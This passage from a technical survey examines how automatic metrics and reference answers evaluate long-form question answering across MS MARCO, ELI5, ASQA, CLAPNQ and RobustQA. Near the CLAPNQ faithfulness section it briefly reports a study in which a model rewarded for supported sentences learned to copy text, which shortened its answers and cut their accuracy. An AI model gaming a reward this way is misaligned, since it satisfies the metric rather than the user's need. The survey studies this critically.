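The first row shows why extraction did so well. For almost two-thirds of the questions, the editor's answer is a string copied from a passage, as in SQuAD. Always choosing the best string would give an average of at least 84, so an extractive system lost little by being unable to compose answers. Finding the right text was the hard part. S-Net's extraction model chose the editor's marked passage for only 38.9% of the questions.

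The gain from composition comes from the last row. When each row's change is weighted by its share of the questions, the last row adds about 4.1 points and the other five together subtract about 0.6. Many of the questions in the last row need a yes or no, words that often don't occur in the passages. Tan and colleagues write that their model solves these questions easily, but a score of 49 on one-word answers means it got about half of them right, no better than a coin toss. Even if the 7% of questions that need a yes or no earned all the marks in that row, the model answered only about three in five of them correctly. S-Net's gain on the benchmark came mostly from being able to answer yes or no at all.

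BLEU-1 did not reflect this gain because the official program pools the words of all the answers before calculating the score, so a one-word answer has little effect. ROUGE-L is averaged over questions, so "yes" counts as much as a paragraph.

### Answers that restate the question

The well-formed answers were further from the passages, partly because the second editors rewrote answers that copied too much. Yang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Multi-span Style Extraction for Generative Reading Comprehension*, found that 63% of the ordinary references in the training set are a single string from the marked passage, but only 13% of the well-formed ones. (On the development set the shares are 45% and 25%.)

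Most of the words still come from the page, though. A program that joined several strings from the question and the marked passage could rebuild the well-formed references with an average ROUGE-L of 90. A typical well-formed answer takes its subject and verb from the question and its new information from the passage, as in "a central air conditioner should last for 10 to 20 years". Yang, Zhang and Zhao's system, which extracts several strings in this way, beat single-string extraction by 13 points on the well-formed references (66.2 to 53.1) but by only half a point on the ordinary ones.

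Microsoft ran separate leaderboards for the two kinds of reference, and many systems entered both. These are their ROUGE-L scores:

| System | Method | Ordinary answers | Well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-doc Enriched BERT | Unpublished | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| People | – | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Masque, short style | Generative | 52.2 | 28.5 |
| Deep Cascade QA | Extractive | 52.0 | 35.1 |
| V-Net | Extractive | 51.6 | 48.4 |
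| Masque, well-formed style | Generative | 48.9 | 49.6 |

The system at the top of the first leaderboard, just ahead of people, loses 21.5 points on the second. Masque shows that copying is not the reason. This generative system, built by Nishida and colleagues, learns both answer styles and switches between them according to a marker at the start of the answer. In its short style, it loses even more than Deep Cascade QA, an extractive system. The well-formed references favour systems that restate the question, whether they copy or compose their answers. V-Net, which Yang, Zhang and Zhao class as extractive, does nearly as well as Masque on these references, although the leaderboard doesn't record whether Baidu adapted it for them.

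With written references, scores thus still depended on matching the style of the people who wrote the references, the same problem that spans had. Microsoft closed both leaderboards in October 2020 because its small team wanted to concentrate on search and because quality had not improved much on either task over the previous year.

### When one word reverses the answer

None of these scores shows whether people would have agreed with the rankings. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*, using DuReader, for which workers wrote the reference answers in their own words. They sampled 500 questions, of which 201 needed a yes or no, 201 asked for one or more entities and 98 asked for a description. Two annotators scored five systems' answers, 2,500 in all, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (a complete answer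 with little padding). The two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.89.

The automatic scores agreed with the annotators much less well:

| Score | Yes-or-no questions | Entity questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L with bonus | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The study illustrates the problem with two sentences about wireless routers, one stating that their radiation "has an impact on people" and the other that it "has no impact on people". In English translation, each sentence has ten words and they differ in only one, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.9 even though they contradict each other. A wrong number in a list of entities lowers the score just as little.

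The bonus in the last row is meant to repair this. DuReader labels each yes-or-no reference as yes, no or depends, and systems can attach the same labels to their answers. If the labels match, the adapted ROUGE-L adds a multiple of the shared sequence, *αL*, to the top and bottom of both precision and recall. Precision, for example, becomes

P = (L + αL) / (n + αL)

For entity questions, the program adds the length of each correct entity in the answer. On a question about whether skipping is aerobic exercise, a correct answer scored 0.09 higher than an uninformative excerpt under ordinary ROUGE-L and 0.28 higher with the bonus (*α* = 1).

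Agreement with the annotators on yes-or-no questions kept rising as Yang and colleagues increased *α*. With a very large *α*, any answer that has the right label and shares a word with the reference scores close to 1, so the score depends mostly on the label rather than the overlap. The fix also requires labels that most datasets don't have. Even with it, the correlation is 0.57, far below the 0.89 between the two annotators.

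Averaging hides much of the error in scores for individual questions. When Yang and colleagues averaged scores over 30 questions at a time, ordinary ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.76 with the annotators' scores overall, 0.84 on entity questions and only 0.66 on yes-or-no questions.

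## ELI5 and ASQA: paragraph answers from a forum and from annotators

Most MS MARCO references are one sentence long, but two later datasets use whole paragraphs. ELI5 took its answers from a web forum, which was free, although the answers are not based on any particular document. ASQA paid trained annotators to write answers that had to contain certain facts.

### Answers chosen by upvotes

Explain Like I'm Five is a section of the discussion site Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collected 272,000 questions posted there up to July 2018, such as how jellyfish function without brains. A question was kept if it and at least one of its answers had a score, meaning upvotes minus downvotes, of at least two. The answer with the highest score became the reference. These answers average 130 words, and almost half the questions ask why something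 happens.

Reddit users don't have to cite sources, so the team looked for documents afterwards. A search returned 100 web pages for each question, and a program cut these down to about 858 words. In a sample of 500 questions, the team found that only 65% of these documents contained the full answer.

Fan and colleagues used ROUGE-L but concluded that ROUGE can't rank a generative system against an extractive one. Their best generative system scored 23.1 and their best extractive one 17.5, yet crowdworkers preferred the generative answer in only 57% of comparisons. They also checked a small sample against the documents and found that 40% of the extractive system's answers were accurate, compared with 19% of the generative system's. Crowdworkers preferred the Reddit answer to any system's answer at least 85.5% of the time.

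### Copying the question five times

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed how little that meant. The leaderboard compares each answer with the Reddit answers to the same question, about 12 on average, and keeps the best match. The team scored some trivial answers and some human ones in the same way:

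| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Longest Reddit answer to the question | 21.2 | – |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Closest pair of Reddit answers to the question | 26.2 | – |

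A random answer to a different question scores only 5 points below a real human answer, and copying the question closes most of that gap. The new system outscored the longest Reddit answer by 3.2 points, but volunteers comparing the two preferred the Reddit answer in 68% of 203 judgments and the system's in 14%, with 18% ties. The scores are slightly unfair to the Reddit answers because each was scored only against the others, and Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them.

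The system's score also rose with answer length. The first tenth of each answer scored 17.4, the first half 23.4, and the whole answer, about 187 tokens, 24.4. When the reference is a short span, extra words only lower the score, but a long reference gives them more chances to match.

The system was supposed to base its answers on Wikipedia paragraphs it retrieved for each question. When Krishna and colleagues replaced these with random paragraphs, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers preferred the answers written from the retrieved paragraphs in 40% of comparisons and those written from random paragraphs in 33%. With a setting that made the system's wording more varied, they slightly preferred the answers written from random paragraphs.

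One possible reason is that the Reddit answers in the training data didn't draw on those paragraphs either, so training did little to teach the system to use them. Another is that the training data contained versions of most of the questions. Fan and colleagues had tried to keep similar questions out of the validation and test sets by comparing their words, but crowdworkers who checked a sample of 300 validation questions found that 81% had a paraphrase in the training set.

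The ROUGE-L scores did not reflect this overlap. The system scored 24.3 on the questions with a paraphrase and 24.8 on the rest, though there were only 53 without one. Researchers still use ELI5's answers as references. For example, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing.

### What experts preferred

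The volunteers in that study were mostly computer science students, who said they struggled to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, from biology to law. The experts compared pairs of answers to recent questions from Explain Like I'm Five and a history forum, and explained each choice. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, so the 260 judgments cost $845.

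Xu and colleagues report that when experts compared a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, they preferred the model's answer 61.8% of the time. That figure is the unweighted average of seven field percentages, which range from 24% in history to 90% in economics and law. The law figure comes from one expert and ten questions, while history had 45 judgments. Counting every judgment equally lowers the model's share to about 54%. Even so, a forum answer that loses to a 2022 model's about half the time is a poor definition of a perfect answer.

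Other pairs compared a highly upvoted Reddit answer with a less popular one. Experts agreed with the voters 62.4% of the time, so ELI5's rule for choosing references is only a little better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then tested how often automatic metrics gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. They used their own data, the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues, and comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

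| Method of choosing | Experts' choices | Krishna and colleagues, human against model | WebGPT, model against model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Longformer, trained on human preferences | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3, trained on human preferences | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Another person | 0.80 | – | 0.73 |

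Picking the longer answer beat both reference-based scores in all three columns. On the comparisons between human and model answers, ROUGE-L did worse than chance, while always picking the human answer would have been right 81% of the time. BERTScore has the same weakness, so recognising paraphrases doesn't solve the problem. The two models trained on human comparisons from WebGPT did little better than picking the longer answer.

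The experts often disagreed too, with a kappa of 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history. When two physicists compared answers about how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, one chose an answer for its technical accuracy, and the other preferred an answer that compared sound to ocean waves. Xu and colleagues recommend scoring qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large set of human preferences between long answers, applies this idea using rubrics that need no reference answer.

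Human evaluation has not become more common as research on long answers has grown. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, found that the share of papers studying long-form generation rose from about 30% to 50% in 2025, while the share of all papers with human evaluation stayed at about 20%.

### Paying for a paragraph

ASQA starts with questions that have more than one correct answer. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two, because a revolution that year replaced one king with another. An earlier dataset, AmbigQA, took such questions from the open version of Natural Questions, split them into their different readings, and stored a short answer to each. For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) had annotators turn each set of short answers into a paragraph that also explained why the answers differ.

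ASQA's 27 annotators went through a training session and an exam. They worked from the list of readings and short answers along with relevant Wikipedia pages, and had to cite a source for any fact they added. Each answer took 15 minutes on average and, at $17.80 an hour, cost about $4.45. ASQA has 6,316 questions, with one answer to each training question and two to each of the others. At that rate, its 8,279 answers would cost about $37,000, excluding annotator training. The answers average 65 words.

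### How far two good answers overlap

Stelmakh and colleagues measured agreement by scoring one person's answer against another's with ROUGE-L. The average was 49.6 out of 100 for ASQA and 16.9 for ELI5. Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues (2024), in *CLAPNQ*, report nearly the same, 0.48 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Their own dataset reaches 0.67, but its second annotators saw the first answer.)

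Two 100-word answers that score 0.16 against each other share only 16 words in the same order, and many of those could be words like "the" and "of". A system that scores 0.16 against one Reddit answer may therefore be as good as a second person, or its answer may be about something else.

Answers often differ in content as well as wording. One question in the expert study asked why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. A Reddit user suggested that growth of the skull and muscles stretches a band of tissue over the scalp. GPT-3's answer cited follicles that are more sensitive to a hormone and more exposed to the sun. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, but noted that neither answer mentioned genetics. If the Reddit answer were the only reference, a system would lose marks for naming other causes.

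More reference answers help only a little. ELI5 has about 12 per question, and even the two most similar answers to a question score 26.2 against each other on average.

Part of ASQA's higher agreement comes from giving both annotators the same list of short answers. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this by asking people to answer 200 of the questions without the list. Their responses contained only about half of the short answers, compared with 98% for the annotators who had the list, but their ROUGE-L was 45.8, not far below the annotators' 49.4. Their score is slightly inflated because they had two references to match and the annotators had one. Even so, ROUGE-L penalized the missing short answers very little.

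### Recovering the short answers from the paragraph

ASQA's combined score adds a check on the facts. For each reading of the question, a language model trained on SQuAD 2.0 reads the system's paragraph and picks out a short answer. Token F1 then compares that string with the stored one. Averaging over the readings of each question, and then over all the questions, gives the recovery score, *D*. The extra words in the paragraph no longer count against the answer directly, because the reading model has already removed them. If *R* is the ROUGE-L score, the combined score, which Stelmakh and colleagues call DR, is

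DR = √(D × R)

This is the geometric mean, which is 0 if either part is 0, so a system can't make up for missing facts with fluent wording.

One question in the dataset asks who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. Its readings cover 2009, when Bill Foster won, and 2013 and 2017, when Rick Kriseman did. Suppose that the reference is "Bill Foster won the 2009 election, and Rick Kriseman won in 2013 and 2017", and that the reading model always finds what the paragraph states. Some possible answers would then score as follows:

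| Answer | ROUGE-L | Recovery | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with the two winners swapped | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Rick Kriseman won in 2013 and 2017" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The reference and 86 words of city history | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The reference and "Rick Baker won in 2016" | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The recovery check detects the swapped names, which barely lower the ROUGE-L score because the other ten words are still in order. Padding lowers the ROUGE-L score but doesn't affect the recovery check. The last answer invents an election, and neither metric penalizes this much. The recovery check covers only the readings on the list, and ROUGE-L treats the false sentence as five extra words.

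T5, a language model, made this kind of error when given five Wikipedia passages. It wrote that Kriseman won an election in 2016, when there was none. It then wrote that Baker won the 2017 race, and in the next sentence that Kriseman had beaten Baker that year. Under containment, T5 would get credit for two of the three short answers, because Kriseman's name appears in the paragraph.

Stelmakh and colleagues compared several systems with people on the development questions. For 45 of those questions, they judged pairs of answers themselves, without knowing who or what had written each answer. The last column gives the share of comparisons each set of answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

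| Source of the answer | ROUGE-L | Recovery | DR | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated eight times | 15.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | – |
| Wikipedia passage, unedited | 30.5 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
| T5 from memory | 33.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 21.1 |
| T5 with one passage | 40.3 | 21.2 | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| T5 with five passages | 43.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| People without the short answers | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
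| Annotators with the short answers | 49.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 | 88.9 |

Unlike on ELI5, copying the question does not work on ASQA, and retrieval matters, since T5's DR roughly doubles when it has passages to read. The recovery score is too low in absolute terms. Judges found that 94% of the readings could be answered from the annotators' paragraphs, but the reading model scored only 77.4.

DR has a correlation of 0.95 with the share of comparisons won, compared with 0.93 for recovery alone and 0.82 for ROUGE-L. These correlations are based on only six sets of answers, two of them written by people, who beat every model on every measure. Among the models, DR ranks T5 with five passages first, while the judges ranked it third, only two comparisons out of 45 behind their first choice. The study shows that DR can separate good answers from poor ones, but not that it can rank systems of similar quality.

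DR also requires a list of the question's possible meanings and their short answers. Few questions have such a list, and a question such as why people go bald has none.

### Reddit references in 2026

Newer measures compare meanings instead of words, but they can fail in the opposite way to ROUGE-L. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 11,515 questions posted to Reddit in September 2025. The reference for each question was Llama 3.1 8B's summary of the replies. The models' answers had BLEU-1 scores below 8% but cosine similarities above 99%. Cosine similarity compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to two texts. Krishnappa and colleagues concluded that the models preserved the meaning in different words.

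Their examples suggest otherwise. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference doesn't mention Earhart and lists mysteries including the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a lost TV remote, but the similarity was 99.52%. Asked for the most common words at work, another model listed words such as "meeting" and "deadline". The reference says that replies included jargon and jokes, and the similarity was 97.95%. The study didn't score answers to unrelated questions, as Krishna and colleagues did for ROUGE-L, so we can't tell how close to 99% an unrelated English text would score.

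A separate test of logical relationships found that the reference supported only 3% to 9% of the answers, contradicted 4% to 7%, and did neither for the rest. Many of the references are also odd targets because they describe a discussion instead of answering the question. For example, nobody asked when they shower would reply that people differ over morning and evening showers.

### Scoring fact by fact

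A more promising approach keeps ASQA's idea of checking for particular facts but takes them from the reference. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) splits both the reference and the system's answer into statements that make sense on their own. For each reference fact, a program finds the most similar statements in the answer, first by wording and then by meaning. A language model then decides whether those statements, alone or together, express the fact. The score is the share of reference facts that the answer covers.

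The team tested the method on two datasets of list questions, QAMPARI and RoMQA, and on ExpertQA, whose references are paragraphs on specialist subjects. The table gives each method's F1 score for identifying the covered facts over 900 sampled cases.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all facts in one prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
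| LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall with Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The same Gemini model did much better when the task was split up. With everything in one prompt, it often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer. The labels treated as correct came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which the team had checked against their own labels on 80 pairs from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA (kappa 0.87 and 0.82). The sample included only facts that at least one method had matched, so facts that every method missed didn't lower any method's score.

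The method does worst on ExpertQA, the dataset most like ELI5. There, 74% of the facts the Qwen version marked as covered were covered, but it found only 44% of the covered facts. Lists are easier because they are already divided into items. In *ListQA*, a model judge marks each item, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on human marks.

Scoring by facts means that the score no longer depends on wording, but it still depends on the choice of reference. Like ASQA's recovery check, LongRecall doesn't penalise false additions, and it gives no credit for a true fact that the reference omits. If the Reddit answer on baldness were the reference, an answer that mentioned genetics would get no credit for it.

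## CLAPNQ: what it takes to write concise answers from one passage

Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM built CLAPNQ (Cohesive Long-form Answers from Passages in Natural Questions), in which each answer is based on a single Wikipedia passage so that a reader can check it quickly. The passages average about 156 words. ELI5's answers aren't tied to any particular document, and an ASQA paragraph usually draws on several.

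CLAPNQ's questions come from a part of Natural Questions that span benchmarks can't use. For about 30,000 questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' annotators marked a paragraph of ordinary text but no short answer. Exact match has nothing to compare an answer with, and the open version of the dataset, from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, leaves these questions out. One asks where the surname Mercado comes from, and another asks who Glumdalclitch was and how she helped Gulliver. The only stored answer was the whole paragraph, most of which was irrelevant.

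The boundary between the two kinds of question is blurred, because nearly all the questions that CLAPNQ uses had only one annotator each. When 25 people marked the blood question described earlier, five decided it had no suitable short answer. One CLAPNQ question asks where a commercial quantity of cobalt-60 would be produced, and the phrase "in nuclear reactors" from the passage would have been a good span.

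### Selecting sentences, then writing

Rosenthal and colleagues kept only passages with more than five sentences, which left 12,657 training and 384 development questions. Seven in-house annotators, whose only job is language annotation, practised on about 100 questions before starting.

In the first round, annotators saw the question, the page title and the passage divided into sentences. They ticked the sentences that answered the question, then wrote a concise answer from them. They could copy and paste, and could skip a badly formed question or a poor passage. They had to confirm that each answer made sense, was concise and was grammatical.

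If the ticked sentences were not next to each other, a second annotator reviewed the answer and could keep it, change it or skip the question. In these cases, copying one continuous string is not enough. For a question about the story of "call of duty zombie", the reference joins the first and last sentences of a passage about *Black Ops III*, leaving out the text between them and a clause about the previous game.

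The final dataset contains only the 2,555 questions that went through both rounds, about a fifth of the starting number. According to the documentation Rosenthal and colleagues published with the data, all but 13 of the answers join non-adjacent sentences. The answers average 57 words, compared with 39 for the first-round training answers. When the two rounds produced different answers, the dataset keeps both as references.

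The team also added 2,391 questions that had no answer in Natural Questions and paired them with randomly chosen passages. A system should decline to answer these, although a few of the passages contain at least part of an answer.

### About half an hour per question

Rosenthal and colleagues say that each task in either round took about five minutes, but they give no total. At that rate, the 13,041 first-round tasks would have taken roughly 1,090 hours. The second round would add at least 210 hours if each of the 2,555 questions needed one more task. The estimated total is about 1,300 hours, or half an hour for each answerable question in the final dataset.

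ASQA's answers took 15 minutes each, or about 20 minutes per question because some questions have two answers. CLAPNQ's tasks were shorter but took more time per question, because the team had to work through five questions to find one that needed separate sentences joined. The team released the single-round answers as extra training data. The CLAPNQ paper states only that the annotators earned more than the minimum wage. At ASQA's rate of $17.80 an hour, 1,300 hours would cost about $23,000.

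### The whole passage outscores the chat models

Rosenthal and colleagues gave several systems each question with the correct passage. These are the results on the development set, where the references average 272 characters:

| Source of the answer | ROUGE-L | Recall | Characters | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large | 18.6 | 11.8 | 33 | 79.9% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, one worked example | 31.9 | 23.6 | 75 | 78.1% |
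| Llama 13B chat | 35.5 | 64.3 | 491 | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | 35.9 | 67.7 | 759 | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.0 | 56.0 | 384 | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.8 | 58.9 | 444 | 37.0% |
| FLAN-T5-Large, tuned on 200 questions | 41.5 | 51.3 | 272 | 89.7% |
| FLAN-T5-Large, tuned on all the training data | 57.2 | 68.3 | 318 | 89.2% |
| The whole passage, unedited | 49.5 | 97.4 | 912 | 0% |

FLAN-T5 was trained on short-answer tasks, including Natural Questions, and its answers of a few words cover little of a 57-word reference. GPT-4's answers include two-thirds of the reference's words but are too long, at 759 characters on the development set and 797 on the test set. Returning the passage as the answer requires no understanding of the question, yet it scores almost 10 points higher than the best chat model.

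Length explains only part of this. GPT-4's answers are shorter than the passages, so their length allows a higher maximum score, yet they score 13.6 points lower. The rest comes from wording, because the annotators built their answers largely by pasting text from the passage. The passage therefore contains nearly every word of the reference answer in nearly the same order, unlike a paraphrase.

The chat models also did not get instructions equivalent to the annotators'. The GPT models were told to base their response on the document, and their prompt did not mention length. Llama's prompt set a limit of 150 words, more than twice the length of a typical reference.

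In *Nash Equilibrium Text*, Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) later tested models on the 300 answerable development questions, requiring each answer to have exactly as many tokens as the reference. OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model with no instruction tuning, still scored only 28.6 on ROUGE-L. ModernBERT-chat, a much smaller instruction-tuned model, scored 54.7 by filling in a row of blanks and revising its choices. The model tuned on CLAPNQ scored close to that, at 57.2, but a system in ordinary use doesn't know how long the ideal answer is.

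Tuning on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, was enough to beat every chat model on ROUGE-L. At five minutes a task, writing and reviewing 100 answers takes about 17 hours, not counting the search for suitable questions. Some of the gain must come from learning the expected form of an answer, as with the 64 examples that helped InstructGPT on Natural Questions. The average answer grew from 33 characters to 272, which is also the average length of the references.

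Researchers can also measure padding without a written reference. *ConCISE* (2025) proposes such a score and compares it with two simpler methods, in which a language model either rates an answer's conciseness from 0 to 10 or picks the more concise of two answers. The rating prompt contains only the answer, so the rating can't account for whether a detail is relevant to the question.

### Measuring faithfulness by copying

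An answer is faithful if the passage supports what it states. Rosenthal and colleagues approximate this by calculating ROUGE-L between the answer and the passage, on the grounds that a good CLAPNQ answer should be extractive. But the length ceiling applies to this score too. An answer of *n* characters copied entirely from a passage of *p* characters scores about

2n / (n + p)

The table compares this ceiling, calculated from the average lengths, with the actual scores:

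| Source of the answer | ROUGE-L against the passage | Approximate ceiling at that length |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large | 7 | 7 |
| FLAN-T5-Large, tuned on all the training data | 51 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 65 |
| Llama 13B chat | 34 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 91 |

Untuned FLAN-T5 seems to copy almost everything it writes, but it has the lowest score because it writes so little. The tuned model is also at its ceiling, so it has apparently learned to copy more text and composes very little. The chat models rephrase much more, and their low scores could come from paraphrases that the passage supports or from invented content.

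A copied answer can also fail to answer the question directly. Asked who is given credit for inventing the printing press, GPT-3.5 replied that it is commonly credited to Johannes Gutenberg. The reference has one sentence about Bi Sheng's movable type in China around 1040 and another about Gutenberg's press in Europe, but never states who gets the credit. Rosenthal and colleagues call GPT-3.5's answer only partly faithful because it omits China. The omission does make the answer less complete, but it answers the question more directly than the reference does.

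In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for faithfulness, measured as the share of its sentences that the passages supported. On ASQA, the share of copied words rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the exact-match score for the short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Copied sentences are almost always supported, so copying was the easiest way to earn the reward.

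The same study suggests that rephrasing is less risky now than it was with GPT-3.5. On CLAPNQ, a model judge found that 3.6% of the sentences the original Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were unsupported by the passages, compared with 14% for the older Llama 3.1 8B.

### Raters who preferred the copy to the reference

Rosenthal and colleagues also had people compare answers from the tuned model, GPT-3.5 and the references. They tested two setups, each with 40 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. In one setup the systems had the correct passage, and in the other they had the three passages that a search ranked highest. Three annotators, who didn't know the source of each answer, rated its faithfulness from 1 to 4 and chose between each pair of answers.

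| Source of the answer | Win rate, correct passage | Faithfulness, correct passage | Win rate, retrieved passages | Faithfulness, retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned FLAN-T5-Large | 66% | 3.7 | 42% | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 3.3 | 35% | 3.0 |
| Reference | 57% | 3.9 | 33% | 3.0 |

With the correct passage, the raters preferred the tuned model's answers even to the references. The researchers looked at examples and found that both answers were good but the raters liked the model's direct copying. This preference agrees with the ROUGE-L scores, on which the tuned model is also well ahead of GPT-3.5.

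The win rates are not quite consistent, however. The paper's appendix says that three raters each compare three pairs of answers per question, and that each win adds one-sixth to a system's score. If each of the nine comparisons has one winner, the three systems' rates sum to 150%. With the correct passage they sum to 157%, so some ties must have counted as wins for both sides. With retrieved passages they sum to 110%, so more than a quarter of the comparisons must have counted for neither side, although the raters had instructions to use ties sparingly. No single rule for ties produces both totals. The order of the systems within each setup may still be right, but the tuned model's fall from 66% to 42% is not a reliable measure of how much worse it did with retrieved passages.

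The sample is also small. The tuned model's nine-point lead over the references amounts to about four questions, and a different sample could reverse it.

The raters were the same people who had written the references, working at a later date. They ranked the model's answers above their own, but they may still have favoured its style, since it had learned from their answers and they had spent weeks writing that way (about 23 working days for each of the seven, based on the estimate of 1,300 hours). Under the instructions, they also judged whether an answer looked "appropriate, useful, concise, and complete", and they often marked long answers down. GPT-3.5's answers would have been easy to spot by their length.

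Other raters don't always like copying. Pham and colleagues trained models to rephrase their sources while keeping each sentence supported, and the trained models copied less than the originals. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs, the original's in 12, and neither in the other 41.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ASQA, where their raters preferred ASQA's references only 40% of the time. They preferred FLAN-T5-Large 65% of the time when it was tuned on CLAPNQ and 63% when it was tuned on ASQA. ASQA's own researchers, also judging blind, had put their annotators' answers first, with 88.9%. The two comparisons used different competing systems and different standards. The IBM raters judged faithfulness to the passages they were given, and some of ASQA's references contain facts that those passages lack.

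### When a search supplies the passages

CLAPNQ's references become less suitable when a system has to find its own passages. The tuned model's ROUGE-L on the test set fell from 57.8 with the correct passage to 41.6 with three retrieved ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 40.3 to 35.0. The tuned model also declined to answer 45.9% of the unanswerable questions, down from 86.8%. Some of its apparent mistakes on these questions may have been good answers, because the search found relevant passages for half of those that raters checked.

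The raters found more than one relevant passage for 26 of the 40 answerable questions and no relevant passage for four. They judged eight of the 40 references unsupported by any retrieved passage. Those references could still be correct, since the annotators wrote them from a passage the search might have missed.

The Glumdalclitch question shows how this affects the scores. According to the reference, she was the daughter of the farmer who captured Gulliver, and she made him a bed and clothes. The search missed the passage containing this information. GPT-3.5 described her as the nurse who cared for Gulliver at the Queen's court, a reasonable answer that shares little wording with the reference. The tuned model copied one sentence identifying her as his nurse and another explaining that Gulliver is a giant in Lilliput and a dwarf in Brobdingnag, but its answer omitted how she helped him.

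## RobustQA and LFRQA: the same questions with spans and with written paragraphs

CLAPNQ has written answers mainly where Natural Questions had no short span, so researchers can't use it to compare the two kinds of reference on the same questions. They can with RobustQA, which stores spans, and LFRQA (long-form RobustQA), which stores paragraphs that annotators wrote by merging those spans. Rujun Han is the first author of both papers, which come mostly from Amazon's AWS AI Labs.

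### Up to three spans per document

*RobustQA* (Han, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tests open-domain question answering beyond Wikipedia. It starts from two collections made for testing search engines. FiQA has finance questions answered in microblogs, reports and news, and LoTTE has questions about lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing, answered on web pages and forums. Both list the relevant documents for each question but don't mark where in them the answer appears.

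Annotators read these documents and marked up to three spans in each. Each span had to be copied exactly from one place in the document and be as short as its meaning allowed. The limit was 16 words, though annotators could add one or two to complete a phrase. Each span counts as a separate correct answer. RobustQA also includes biomedical questions from BioASQ and quiz questions from SearchQA, both existing datasets.

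More than 20 data professionals did the annotation, each earning over $15 an hour. The team could afford only one annotator per question, so the paper has no measure of how often two annotators would have chosen the same spans.

How and why questions are much more common here than in Natural Questions, and the answers are longer. The average finance span has 9.4 words, compared with 2.3 for Natural Questions. The systems tested in 2023 had been trained on Natural Questions and still gave very short answers. Asked how to work out the rent to charge your own business for space in your house, one answered "100%" and another "assess rent levels". A two-word answer taken from inside a nine-word span gets a token F1 of at most 0.36. Atlas, the best system, scored 62.4 on Natural Questions and 21.3 on finance.

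### Merging the spans into a paragraph

In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators turn the spans into paragraphs. Each annotator saw the question, all the relevant documents and the highlighted spans on one page, and combined the spans into a single coherent answer. They could add other helpful information from the documents, but leaving out any highlighted span counted as a failure. They cited the supporting documents after each sentence. The team used these citations to check the work and removed them before scoring.

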